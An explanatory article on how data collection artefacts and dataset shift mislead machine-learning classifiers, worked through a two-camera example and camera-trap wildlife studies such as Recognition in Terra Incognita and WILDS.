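# Data collection artefacts and dataset shift in machine learning

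## How the gathering of data misleads a model

A collection artefact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how people gathered, processed or labelled the data rather than from what they meant to study. A fixed camera puts the same hillside behind every animal. A hospital's scanner leaves its own contrast and markings on every X-ray, and annotators paid to write hundreds of sentences fall into habits of phrasing. A model can use the hillside, the markings or the phrasing to predict the label, instead of the animal, the disease or the meaning. It will then do well on more data from the same collection but may do badly on data from elsewhere. Dataset shift is the statistical term for a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and use.

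### Training, tests and the shared distribution

A classifier is a model that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y, such as the name of a species. Developers gather inputs that people have already labelled, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match those labels as often as possible. A model could match every label by memorising the examples, so developers keep part of the collection, the test set, out of training and count the model's errors on it.

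Researchers usually split their data into training and test sets at random. This ensures that the items in both sets follow the same joint distribution P(x, y), meaning that every combination of input and label has the same probability in both. The test score is then a fair estimate of how well the model will do on further items from that distribution, but not on items from any other. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, point out that textbook methods assume identical distributions, and give the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to build while the spam changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, repeat a description of this assumption as "the big lie in machine learning".

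A source is the place, device, institution or period an item came from, such as one camera location or one hospital. An internal test uses unseen items from the same sources as the training data. Splitting a dataset at random normally produces this kind of test. An external test uses items from sources that contributed no training data. Prevalence is the share of items in a group with a given label, so if 5% of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, the prevalence of pneumonia there is 5%.

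Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Medical studies often instead report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### An example with two cameras

Suppose two automatic wildlife cameras supply equal numbers of images. Coyotes appear in 90% of camera A's images and bobcats in the other 10%, while camera B has the opposite mix. The background clearly shows which camera took an image. The animal is harder to make out, because it may be blurred, distant or half behind a bush. Its appearance indicates the right species 80% of the time and, given the species, does not depend on the camera. What is the best predictor of species on these data?

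Over the whole collection the species are equally common, so the odds start at one to one, and by Bayes' rule each clue multiplies them. Camera A multiplies the odds of a coyote by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A coyote-like appearance multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a bobcat-like one divides them by 4. On a logarithmic scale the clues add:

log-odds of coyote = ±ln 9 ± ln 4 = ±2.20 ± 1.39

The first sign is plus for camera A, and the second is plus for an animal that looks like a coyote. A positive sum means "coyote", and the camera's term is always larger than the animal's. When an animal at camera A looks like a bobcat, the sum is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, so the animal is still 69% likely to be a coyote. The best predictor therefore predicts "coyote" for every image from A and "bobcat" for every image from B, and it scores 90%, compared with 80% for a predictor that uses only the animal's appearance.

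Suppose someone installs a third camera at a place that looks like camera A's but where the two species are equally common. The first predictor labels every animal a coyote and scores 50%, while the predictor that uses the animal itself still scores 80%. If only one animal in ten at the new place were a coyote, the first predictor would score 10%, far worse than tossing a coin.

The training worked correctly, and the resulting predictor is optimal for the data as collected. More images from the same two cameras would only confirm this, and a larger model could not do better on such data. The predictor scores ten points higher on an internal test than the one the developers wanted, so a team that chose its model by internal score would choose the predictor that fails.

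If the model reports its full log-odds and not just an answer, its AUC is about 0.95 on the two original cameras and 0.80 at the third, where its accuracy is 50%. Coyote-like animals still get a higher score there than bobcat-like ones (3.58 against 0.81), but both scores are on the "coyote" side of zero. A model that used only the background would have an AUC of 0.90 on the original cameras and 0.5 at the third. Accuracy can collapse because the threshold is badly placed or because the model has no information about animals, and the AUC helps to tell which.

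The set-up simplifies a real one. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a "different and peculiar" mix of species at each camera location, and many more errors at new locations than at familiar ones.

### Shortcuts

"Camera A, therefore coyote" is a shortcut, a rule that a model learns because it predicts the label in the collected data, though it is not the rule the model was meant to learn. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each predicted the label, and the network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout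 changed.

As long as the test pictures share the layout of the training pictures, no test score can distinguish the three rules. Nothing in the data shows that shape is the right rule either; the developers prefer it. The model's design also matters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so it could not have learned the shortcut based on position.

Data collection creates some shortcuts, but not all. Cows often stand on grass, so a model that detects grass instead of cows is using a real correlation, even if it misses a cow on a beach. A pneumonia classifier that can tell which hospital an X-ray came from can use a link between hospital and disease that results from how the dataset was assembled. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a dataset's size does not protect against either kind of shortcut, because large and varied datasets still contain systematic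 biases.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more formal definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides in training, but adds none in deployment. Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious part. The background in the camera example is spurious in this sense. Among animals that look like bobcats, those at camera A are mostly coyotes, but every image from the third camera has the same background, so the background doesn't help there. Under this definition, whether relying on the background is a fault depends on where the model is used. If the model served only cameras A and B, and their mix of species stayed the same, the background would be good evidence.

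*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives a version of the same result for continuous measurements. Its model contains a spurious measurement with mean ±μₛ and a core measurement with mean ±μ꜀, each with variance 1. For items where both measurements agree with the label, the best linear rule weights them in proportion to μₛ and μ꜀, so a stronger artefact gets more weight. For items where the spurious measurement conflicts with the label, the best rule gives it a negative weight. If μₛ is larger than μ꜀, the best rule for the agreeing items misclassifies more than half of the conflicting ones.

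In both of these examples, the model learns the shortcut because it predicts the label well. Models also learn shortcuts that predict the training labels less accurately than the intended rule would. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies this situation, in which the core features are enough to label every example correctly but are harder to learn. The spurious features are right only most of the time, so an ideal learner would ignore them.

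Real networks often rely on spurious features, and one explanation is that they learn these features faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that a spurious feature that is strong and frequent enough relative to the core feature grows faster at the start of training and then dominates the output. The usual training objective adds to the problem because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, it encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor.

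*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) proposes a way around this. A generative classifier models how the whole input arises from each label, so it cannot rely on just a few spurious features. That should help when a model would otherwise learn an easy shortcut and look no further. It would not help with the two cameras, because according to the paper, such a classifier should weight features by how consistently they go with the label, and there the background goes with the species more consistently than the animal's appearance does. Better training can remove a shortcut that a model learned because it was easy, but removing one that is optimal for the data requires other data or knowledge from outside them.

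Direct experimental evidence shows that internal tests favour shortcuts. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, re-saved every training image in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They assigned each class of object a randomly chosen setting and varied the probability that an image received its class's setting rather than an arbitrary one. Then they trained a standard image network on each version. As the link between setting and class grew stronger, accuracy rose on test photographs re-saved by the same scheme and fell on the original test photographs. Weak links did no noticeable harm, and the strong ones were far stronger than any that occur naturally in ImageNet, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how much damage it does in ordinary collections.

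The best-known example of a shortcut is probably fiction. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had learned to recognise the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on days with different weather from those without. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen traced printed versions back to 1992 and found that they contradict one another on almost every detail and lead to no primary source. Branwen suggested that the story likely began with a question about brightness that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speaker in the 1960s, which nobody seems to have settled.

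### Kinds of dataset shift

A shortcut does harm when the distribution changes, and the possible remedies depend on how it changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts, and proposed a common set of definitions. Dataset shift means that the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between training and use. One can factor this distribution as P(y|x)P(x) or as P(x|y)P(y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

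- **Covariate shift**: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have which habits, but the risk that goes with a given habit remains.
- **Prior shift**: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Spam may rise from a third of all email to two thirds while individual spam messages read as they always did.
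- **Concept shift**: P(y|x) changes, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. In the strict definition P(x) stays the same.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie these definitions to the direction of causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior shift for problems in which the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. In the second kind of problem, they define concept shift as a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays constant.

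Covariate shift is the mildest of the three. As Storkey stresses, a model that has P(y|x) right everywhere is still right when P(x) changes. Covariate shift does harm when the model is too simple to be right everywhere and fits best where the training data were dense. Practitioners therefore reweight the training items to resemble the data the model will be used on. Concept shift is much worse, because the old labels are then evidence for the wrong rule.

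Sample selection is a cause of shift and not another kind of it. Let s = 1 for an item that enters the training data and s = 0 for one that does not. If the items in use follow P(x, y), the training data follow

P(x, y | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) P(x, y) / P(s = 1)

and everything depends on the factor P(s = 1 | x, y). If it is constant, the sample is fair and there is no shift. Selection that depends only on x can produce covariate shift, and selection that depends only on y can produce prior shift. When it depends on both, Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn, any of the three kinds may follow, alone or together. Such selection is easy to commit without noticing. Storkey mentions surveys at railway stations, where hurried commuters refuse to answer, and sensors that fail in just the conditions that would give extreme readings. Data cleaning can do it too, when someone throws out illegible handwriting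 and some letters are illegible more often than others.

The two-camera dataset is an example of selection on both species and background. Suppose that in some region each species and each background accounts for half of all animal sightings, and that the two are independent. A collection process would reproduce the dataset exactly if it kept 90% of the sightings of coyotes on background A and bobcats on background B, but only 10% of the others. Each species and each background would still make up half of the data, so checking those totals would not reveal the selection. But the chance that an animal on background A is a coyote would have risen from 50% to 90%.

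A single decision about where to put cameras can change several properties of the data at once. The table compares the original data with data from two possible new locations. Both locations have a background like camera A's, and the comparison assumes that appearance stays 80% reliable.

| | Cameras A and B | New place, 50% coyotes | New place, 20% coyotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with an A-like background | 50% | 100% | 100% |
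| Prevalence of coyotes | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a coyote, given an A-like background and a bobcat-like animal | 69% | 20% | 6% |
| Accuracy when going by the background | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy when going by the animal | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the last column, P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) have all changed. The new camera may also use infrared instead of the white flash the old ones used, so the same coyote would produce a different image. Storkey calls this domain shift, meaning that the process that turns an object into a measurement changes while the object stays the same. The 80% in the bottom row would then be unreliable too.

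Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors of the joint distribution change, calling them rarer than the others and currently impossible to solve. It is hard to accept that they are rarer in data from a handful of sources, since a third camera was enough to produce one. They are impossible to solve only for someone who has nothing but the original data. Among images with an A-like background, the move to a new place is a simple prior shift, in which the share of coyotes falls from 90% to 50% or 20% while each species looks the same. A biologist who knows the local mix can replace the camera's 2.20 in the sum with the log-odds of that mix and get back to 80%.

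## Camera traps: familiar and new locations

Camera traps are a real version of the two-camera example. A camera trap is a camera left strapped to a tree or post, where it takes pictures whenever its sensor detects heat or movement. Biologists use the pictures to learn which animals live in an area and how their numbers change, but someone has to sort the pictures first. Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2019), in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, report that the biologists they worked with labelled about three images a minute and spent close to 500 hours per project on the task. At a given location, moving branches, passing cars or hikers may trigger up to 70% of the pictures. A classifier that could sort pictures from any camera would save a great deal of time.

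One published classifier identified the animals correctly in 96.6% of images from the Serengeti. Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025), who cite this result in *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, warn that most such studies test only at locations that also supplied training images. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery and colleagues (2018) measured how much worse a classifier does at locations that supplied none.

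### What comes with a location

When people photograph animals, they choose the subject, centre it and wait until it is in focus. Nobody does this at a camera trap, so the animal may be a blur, a tail at the edge of the frame or a flank that fills the picture because it is so close. According to the abstract of the 2018 study, there is "no human bias" in such images.

That is true of when a camera takes a picture, but not of where it is placed. Kolowski and Forrester (2017), in *Camera trap placement and the potential for bias due to trails*, set up pairs of cameras in a Virginia forest. In each pair, one camera faced a fallen log or a trail worn by animals, and the other, within 15 metres where possible, faced neither. Some species appeared up to 9.7 times as often at the log or trail. Greco, Salvatori and colleagues (2025), in *Placement matters*, compared 59 cameras on trails in an Italian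 national park with 59 at random spots. The trail cameras recorded an average of eight species each, and the others four. Carnivores appeared mainly on trails, where hoofed animals made up a smaller share of the pictures.

A camera's mix of species depends on the habitat and on which way a biologist happened to point it. Caltech warns in its description of the 2018 study's dataset that "overcoming these priors can be difficult". The priors are the expectations about species that come with a location, like the ±2.20 in the two-camera sum.

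The background reveals the location and usually changes little from one picture to the next, but it can change over time. In the Caltech pictures, one location looks quite different at three times of year, and at another, weeds grew up in front of the camera. Cameras can also differ between locations. The iWildCam paper by Beery and colleagues shows pictures from three locations with three types of camera, two with an infrared flash and one with a white flash. The camera's height and angle, and the path that animals take past it, affect which side of the animals it records and from how far away. All of these things change at once when a classifier is used on pictures from a new camera.

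### The design of the study

The images came from the United States Geological Survey and the National Park Service, whose biologists had labelled them. All the cameras were in the American Southwest, so that new locations would give new views of familiar species rather than introduce new species. Beery and colleagues took 57,868 images at 20 locations from a larger collection of 243,187 images at 140 locations. They sorted the animals into 15 classes, some for single species such as the coyote and others for broader groups such as rodents. People also drew a box around each animal.

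Ten of the 20 locations supplied the training data. Images taken there on even days went into training, apart from a small validation set, which developers use to decide when to stop training. Images taken there on odd days formed the internal test. Of the ten new locations, nine formed the external test and one was used for external validation. The authors call the familiar locations "cis" and the new ones "trans", from the Latin for "on this side" and "across". The training set had 13,553 images, the internal test 15,827 and the external test 23,275.

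Alternating the days between training and testing prevents seasonal changes from affecting the comparison. If the training images came from spring and the test images from autumn, the vegetation and the animals would differ even at the familiar locations. But every day in the internal test is next to a training day, so a raccoon that walks the same path every night will appear in both sets. The internal test therefore measures performance under nearly ideal conditions.

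The classifier was Inception V3, a convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Beery and colleagues saved two versions of each model during training, one when it did best on the internal validation set and one when it did best at the external validation location. They used the second for the external test. A team with no labelled images from a new location could not choose when to stop training this way, so its results there might be somewhat worse.

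### More than twice the errors

The table shows the share of images, excluding those with no animal, for which the network's top prediction was wrong. For the results in the lower half of the table, the network received only the part of each image inside the hand-drawn box.

| | Familiar locations | New locations | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, one frame | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
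| Whole image, most confident frame of a sequence | 17.70% | 34.53% | 95% |
| Whole image, any frame of a sequence correct | 14.92% | 28.69% | 92% |
| Cropped animal, one frame | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Cropped animal, most confident frame of a sequence | 7.06% | 15.77% | 123% |
| Cropped animal, any frame of a sequence correct | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

Many of the cameras take several frames, about a second apart, each time something triggers them, and the sequence rows score these frames together. An animal that is blurred in one frame may be clear in the next. In the "most confident" rows, the answer for a sequence is the network's highest-confidence answer from any frame. The "any frame" rows count a sequence as correct if the network got at least one frame right. The paper calls this an oracle because no real system could achieve it without knowing which frame to trust.

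Extra frames reduce errors at both familiar and new locations, but not enough to offset the effect of moving to a new location. Even with the oracle, the network's error rate at new locations is higher than its single-frame error rate at familiar ones (28.69% against 19.06% for whole images, and 12.06% against 8.14% for crops).

Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than classifying them did. A detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Beery and colleagues trained detectors with a single class, "animal". A box counts as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the animals that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision, and average precision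 is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all classes, and here there was only one.

The detection score was about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. The shortfall from a perfect score thus grew by a little more than a quarter, while the classifier's error more than doubled. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. This is what one would expect if species shortcuts were at work. A hillside may indicate that the animal on it is probably a coyote, but it does not help much in locating the animal in the picture. However, telling a bobcat from a cat is also a finer distinction than telling an animal from a bush, and may need more varied examples for that reason alone.

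The study also gives an estimate of how much more data would compensate for a new location. Beery and colleagues compared each class's error with its number of training examples and fitted lines to the results. Going by these lines, a class needs about 500 examples to reach a given error at familiar locations and 10,000 to reach the same error at new ones. (The measure of error is one minus the area under the precision–recall curve. The paper calls this area "AUC", but it is not the AUC defined earlier.)

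The twentyfold difference is a weak estimate. The average r² of the lines is 0.261, so the number of examples accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in error. The upper figure is also far outside the data. *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, a follow-up by Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019), reports that the largest class in the training set, opossums, had just 2,514 images. It is safer to conclude only that new locations require many more examples.

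### Controls and an attempted remedy

The gap might have causes other than what the network learned about particular places. Some cameras take far more pictures than others, so a few busy ones could dominate the training. Ten locations might also be too few. Beery and colleagues ran controls for the number of images per location and the number of locations, and the gap remained.

The number of cameras and the number of pictures are easy to confuse, because adding cameras normally adds pictures too. More pictures from the same camera mostly repeat a scene the network has already learned, whereas a new camera adds a different background, angle and mix of species. Small differences between such experiments deserve little weight. Accuracy at new locations is 83.4% in the paper's supplement, while the main results imply 80.4% for cropped animals.

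The authors also tried adversarial domain adaptation, a training method that discourages a network from keeping information about which group of data an image belongs to. This might have helped if the network had relied on clues to the location, but it brought no improvement. According to Beery and colleagues, Stefan Schneider, who won the 2018 iWildCam competition, also tried a model meant to remove associations with location and found no overall gain.

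Neither failure is good evidence that the networks ignored location. The method may not have removed the location information, or it may have removed too much, because features that identify the species also give some indication of the camera when the mix of species differs between cameras.

### Did the network learn the background?

The common explanation for these results is that the network learned the background rather than the animal. Ecologists often put this cautiously. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, which presents a tool for classifying camera-trap images, states only that the problem "is thought to arise" from differences in background, and Mesnage and colleagues write that models "may" struggle because they overfit to particular backgrounds. This caution is justified, because the 2018 study does not establish the cause. It shows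 that one kind of network made more than twice as many errors at nine new locations as at ten familiar ones in the same region, but many things change with the location.

The extreme form of the explanation, that the network learned only backgrounds, is certainly wrong. Such a network would have little useful information at a new location, yet this one correctly identified 59% of the animals from whole images and 80% from crops, with 15 classes to choose from. It must have learned a good deal about animals. *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife* gives similar evidence for another network, trained to recognise 20 African species. The pixels that most affected its answers sometimes showed the same features that people learn to look for. How much the background also contributed is still an open question.

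Of the study's comparisons, cropping comes closest to testing whether the background misleads the network at new locations. If it does, removing most of the background should narrow the gap in error between new and familiar locations. Cropping roughly halved the gap in percentage points, from 22 to 11, but relative to the error at familiar locations, the gap grew from 115% to 140%. Moving to a new location multiplies the odds of an error (the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one) by 3.0 for whole images and by 2.7 for crops, so cropping made little difference on this scale. The background can therefore look like half of the problem or hardly any of it, depending on which measure is cited.

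A further difficulty is that cropping also enlarges the animal. The network shrinks every input to 299 by 299 pixels, so a distant mouse covers only a few pixels when the input is the whole image but fills the frame when the input is a crop. This probably explains much of the improvement at familiar locations, where the error fell from 19% to 8%. The background at those locations is a helpful clue to the species, so removing it should if anything have raised the error. Crops also keep some information about the location, because they include the background immediately around the animal, as Mesnage and colleagues point out, and have the same lighting and flash as the whole image.

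Errors could also rise at the nine new locations without any shortcut if more of the animals there were hard to identify. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the overall mix of species is similar in the two tests, although Beery and colleagues noticed in their follow-up that no deer appear in the images from new locations. But the totals hide large differences between individual cameras, just as balanced totals hid the selection in the two-camera dataset. A network that had learned how common each species is at each of the ten familiar cameras would apply the wrong frequencies at each of the nine new ones, even if these errors cancelled out in the overall mix.

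Chance is harder to rule out because the external test has more than 23,000 images but only nine locations. Frames from one camera resemble each other so closely that the number of locations matters more than the number of images. The nine locations were chosen at random, which prevents a deliberate or systematic difference, but they could still happen to include several dark or overgrown places where any classifier would do badly.

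### Pasted deer

The follow-up study came closer to separating the animal from its background. Beery, Liu and colleagues chose deer because the training set contained only 44 images of them. They added 65 new locations to the external data to test on about 6,000 deer. To find out whether the network had memorised each deer together with its background or the deer alone, they cut the 44 training deer out of their images and pasted them at random onto real camera-trap pictures that contained no animal.

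They trained one network with 100,000 of these composites and another with the original deer images repeated to make up the same number. Repeating the images gave worse results than adding none, but the composites greatly reduced errors on deer at new locations. Both networks were trained on the same 44 deer in the same poses and light, so the improvement came from placing the deer against other backgrounds and at other positions in the frame. This is the best evidence from these cameras that the link between animal and background harms performance.

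A weakness of the experiment is that the empty pictures came from the test locations as well as the training locations, so the network encountered the new backgrounds before the test. Mesnage and colleagues, who tried a similar method on images from the Serengeti, also took their backgrounds from the test locations. They found a much smaller benefit, a relative gain of 8% ± 2% in mean average precision at new locations.

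Beery, Liu and colleagues also added computer-generated deer and varied one property at a time. Varying the pose, the lighting and the animal model each helped at new locations, as backgrounds had, and simulated night-time pictures helped most. An equal mixture of pasted and generated deer gave the best results, cutting the error on deer at new locations from about 78% to 36%.

They also found that the animals tended to repeat their behaviour. Almost every deer image in the internal test closely resembled at least one training image, even though the pictures were taken on different days. A network can label such an image correctly just by matching it to the similar training image, whether it matches the animal or the hillside. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the internal test was too easy, and a network could do badly at new locations without relying more on the background than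 on the animal.

Errors on cropped images in the 2018 study also suggest that pose matters. In one sequence from a new location, the network misclassified a bobcat as a raccoon when the animal appeared in an unfamiliar pose. The effect of camera type is harder to examine. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses the dataset to test new methods, notes that there is no information on which camera models took the images.

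### Cows and seals

The most familiar image from the 2018 study is its opening figure, which shows three photographs of cows, none taken by a camera trap. Each appears with the labels it received from Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. Clarifai recognised the cow in an Alpine pasture, but it missed the cow in one beach photograph and classified it poorly in the other. Geirhos and colleagues cite the study for this example when they describe grass as a shortcut for "cow".

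The figure illustrates the idea well but is much weaker evidence than the experiments. It shows three hand-picked photographs, and readers do not know what data the service's model was trained on. The pictures differ in animal and viewpoint as well as scenery. The link between cows and grass also exists outside any dataset, whereas the camera-trap results depend on where a few biologists put their cameras.

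A direct test would keep the animal the same and change only the background, which none of the experiments in the 2018 study does. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) runs a test of this kind on a seal detector, placing 44 seals in front of 15 new backgrounds each, including offices and city streets. The detector no longer detected the seal in 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4%. This happened most often on beaches, at 31.8%, where sand or rocks sometimes hid part of the animal, and almost never in offices and cities.

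That result does not apply to a species classifier, because a detector with one class cannot use the background to choose between animals. Testing whether a species classifier does so would require pasting a bobcat from one camera-trap location into the background of another, where most of the animals are coyotes. The errors should shift towards "coyote" if the network had learned to associate places with species, but spread over other classes as well if the new background were merely confusing.

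## Camera traps since 2018: detectors, larger datasets and local adaptation

The 2018 study trained its network on images from ten cameras. Researchers have since used images from hundreds, and many now run a general animal detector before the species classifier. They have also begun to adapt foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data. Error rates at new locations have fallen but remain higher than at locations in the training data.

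### From ten cameras to hundreds

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for measuring the effect of real shifts, includes 203,029 camera-trap images from 323 cameras in several countries. The images come from the 2020 iWildCam competition and are divided into 182 classes, including "empty". The benchmark's developers randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to external validation and 48 to the external test. The internal test uses images from the training cameras, taken on days not used for training.

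Their main measure is macro F1. The F1 score for one species is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the model's precision and R its recall for that species, and macro F1 is the unweighted average over all classes. Rare species therefore count as much as common ones, which suits conservation work because the rare ones often matter most.

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet.

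| | Familiar cameras, test | New cameras, validation | New cameras, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 |
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 62.7% | 71.6% |

The gap between familiar and new cameras remained even with 24 times as many training cameras as in the 2018 study. Its size depends on the measure. Macro F1 is 16 points lower on the new test cameras, but accuracy is only four points lower. About a third of all images are empty, and these count towards accuracy like any others. Accuracy also differs by nine points between the new validation cameras and the new test cameras, more than twice the difference between the familiar and new test cameras. *WILDS* attributes this partly to a smaller share of empty images at the validation cameras. Macro F1 also depends on which cameras are sampled, because it averages over the classes present in their images.

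A cleaner comparison would test two models on the same images, after training one of them on other images from those cameras. The developers recommend this in general and do it for several of their datasets. They didn't do it for the camera traps because they expected that dividing so many cameras at random would make the two sets about equally hard. The two groups of new cameras differ enough that the 16 points are a rough figure.

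Special training methods did not help much here. The best one the developers tried reached an external macro F1 of 32.8, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training. These scores are hardly distinguishable given the variation between runs, and the other methods did worse than ordinary training.

The developers also left out MegaDetector, an animal detector that the top competitors in the original competition had relied on. Its training data were not public, so nobody could run controlled experiments with it. The benchmark's scores therefore measure what more cameras can do for an ordinary classifier, not what a working project could achieve.

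### Finding the animal, then naming it

In 2018, models that detected animals transferred to new locations much better than models that identified species. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes a two-stage system based on this difference. A general detector, which became MegaDetector, draws a box around each animal without identifying the species. The software sets aside images with no high-confidence box, then crops the boxed animals and passes them to a classifier, the only part that each project has to train on its own species.

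The team tested the first stage on 4.8 million images from six regions of Idaho. The project owner estimated that it removed about 80% of the images from manual review. Average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 across regions, and the detector handled snow well although it had never trained on a snowy camera-trap image. It mistook branches and rocks for animals, but because the background was fixed, the team could remove these errors by deleting boxes that stayed in the same position for many frames in a row.

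Crops keep some background, so a classifier trained on them has to handle more than the animal's pixels, contrary to what the 2019 paper suggests. Some teams add more background on purpose. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), for example, in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, enlarge every bounding box by 50% to keep some context.

Cropping still helps considerably. SpeciesNet, a Google classifier with more than 2,000 labels, takes MegaDetector's crops as input. Its developers, Gadot and colleagues, compared crops with whole images on a large dataset in 2024. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) puts the improvement in macro F1 at around 25%. Part of the gain may come from the animal appearing larger in the picture, as with the crops in the 2018 study.

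A test on African images suggests that using two stages helps at new sites. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared a two-stage system, DeepFaune-SSA, with two single-stage detectors, which find and identify animals in one pass. All three had learned to identify species from the same regional images, and were tested on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, drawn from datasets not used in training. DeepFaune-SSA identified the species correctly in 90.1% of images, compared with 55.6% and 54.7% for the single-stage detectors.

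The single-stage detectors found no animal in about a quarter of the images, compared with 1.6% for DeepFaune-SSA. They correctly named 72% of the animals they found, while the figure for the two-stage system works out at about 92%. Missed animals and wrong names therefore each account for roughly half of the difference between the systems. Fergus argues that the comparison isolates the effect of architecture because the regional data were the same. But MegaDetector had also trained on millions of images from many other projects, and the classifier started from a foundation model, so the two-stage system's advantage may come as much from this extra data as from the division into stages.

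Such failures are hard to predict from internal test scores. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean average precision of 0.984 for a single-stage detector of British wildlife, tested on images from the same pool of sites and cameras as its training data. It leaves testing at new sites to future work. The African detectors cover other species and were scored with a different measure, but their results are a good reason to wait for that test before assuming the British detector will perform as well elsewhere.

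### Which backgrounds to paste

Pasting an animal onto an empty picture replaces its background, as in the experiment with the deer, whereas cropping only removes it. The composite keeps the animal's species label and is added to the training data. Empty pictures are plentiful, and a project can collect them at a new location before anyone has labelled an animal there.

Augmentation means adding altered copies of training items. The simplest copy-paste version pastes any animal onto any background. In 2023, Gao and colleagues proposed a more selective method, targeted augmentation, which takes into account which species could occur in a place. It is selective because a background reveals the habitat as well as the particular camera. Recognising the camera doesn't help elsewhere, but habitat remains a good clue to the species at cameras that were not in the training data.

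Suppose that 90% of the antelopes at forest cameras belong to one species and 10% to a similar one, that grassland cameras have the opposite mix, and that this holds at both old and new cameras. As in the two-camera example, an animal's appearance indicates the right species 80% of the time. If a team pastes antelopes at random onto both habitats, the background doesn't predict the species in training, so the best model relies on appearance alone and scores 80% at a new camera. If the team instead pastes forest antelopes only onto other forest backgrounds and grassland antelopes only onto other grassland ones, the habitat still predicts the species, though the particular hillside no longer does. The best model then scores 90% at both old and new cameras.

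The same nine-to-one odds caused the failure at the third camera, but they help here because they hold wherever the model will be used. The rule for choosing backgrounds must not be too narrow, though. If each species could be pasted only onto backgrounds from the few cameras that had already photographed it, much of the link between camera and species would remain.

Models can also use location information that is not in the image. SpeciesNet filters its predictions by the country where a picture was taken, so it can rule out species not found there without inferring the country from the vegetation.

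### Pretrained models and fine-tuning

The 2018 dataset is still in use, so old and new classifiers can be compared fairly directly. *WildIng* reports results for WildCLIP, a camera-trap version of CLIP, a foundation model that matches pictures with text. After training on images from the 2018 training locations, WildCLIP misclassified 8.3% of cropped animals at familiar locations and 15.5% at new ones. The 2018 network misclassified 8.1% and 19.6% of crops, respectively. Performance at familiar locations has hardly changed, while errors at new locations have fallen by about a fifth.

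Unlike the older test, the newer one includes only images in which MegaDetector found an animal, and this may have excluded some of the hardest. Even so, WildCLIP makes nearly twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones.

Moving between continents is much harder. *WildIng* also describes a version of CLIP with an adapter, a small trainable module added to a frozen model. After training on images from the Serengeti, it identified 84.8% of animals in other Serengeti images, but only 16.2% at the new locations in the 2018 dataset from the United States. Much of this drop comes from the change in species rather than backgrounds, because the Serengeti data have 46 classes and the American data 16, with largely different animals. A better baseline is CLIP before any of this training, which identified 34.7% of the same American animals from the species names alone. Training on African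 wildlife therefore roughly halved its accuracy on the American images.

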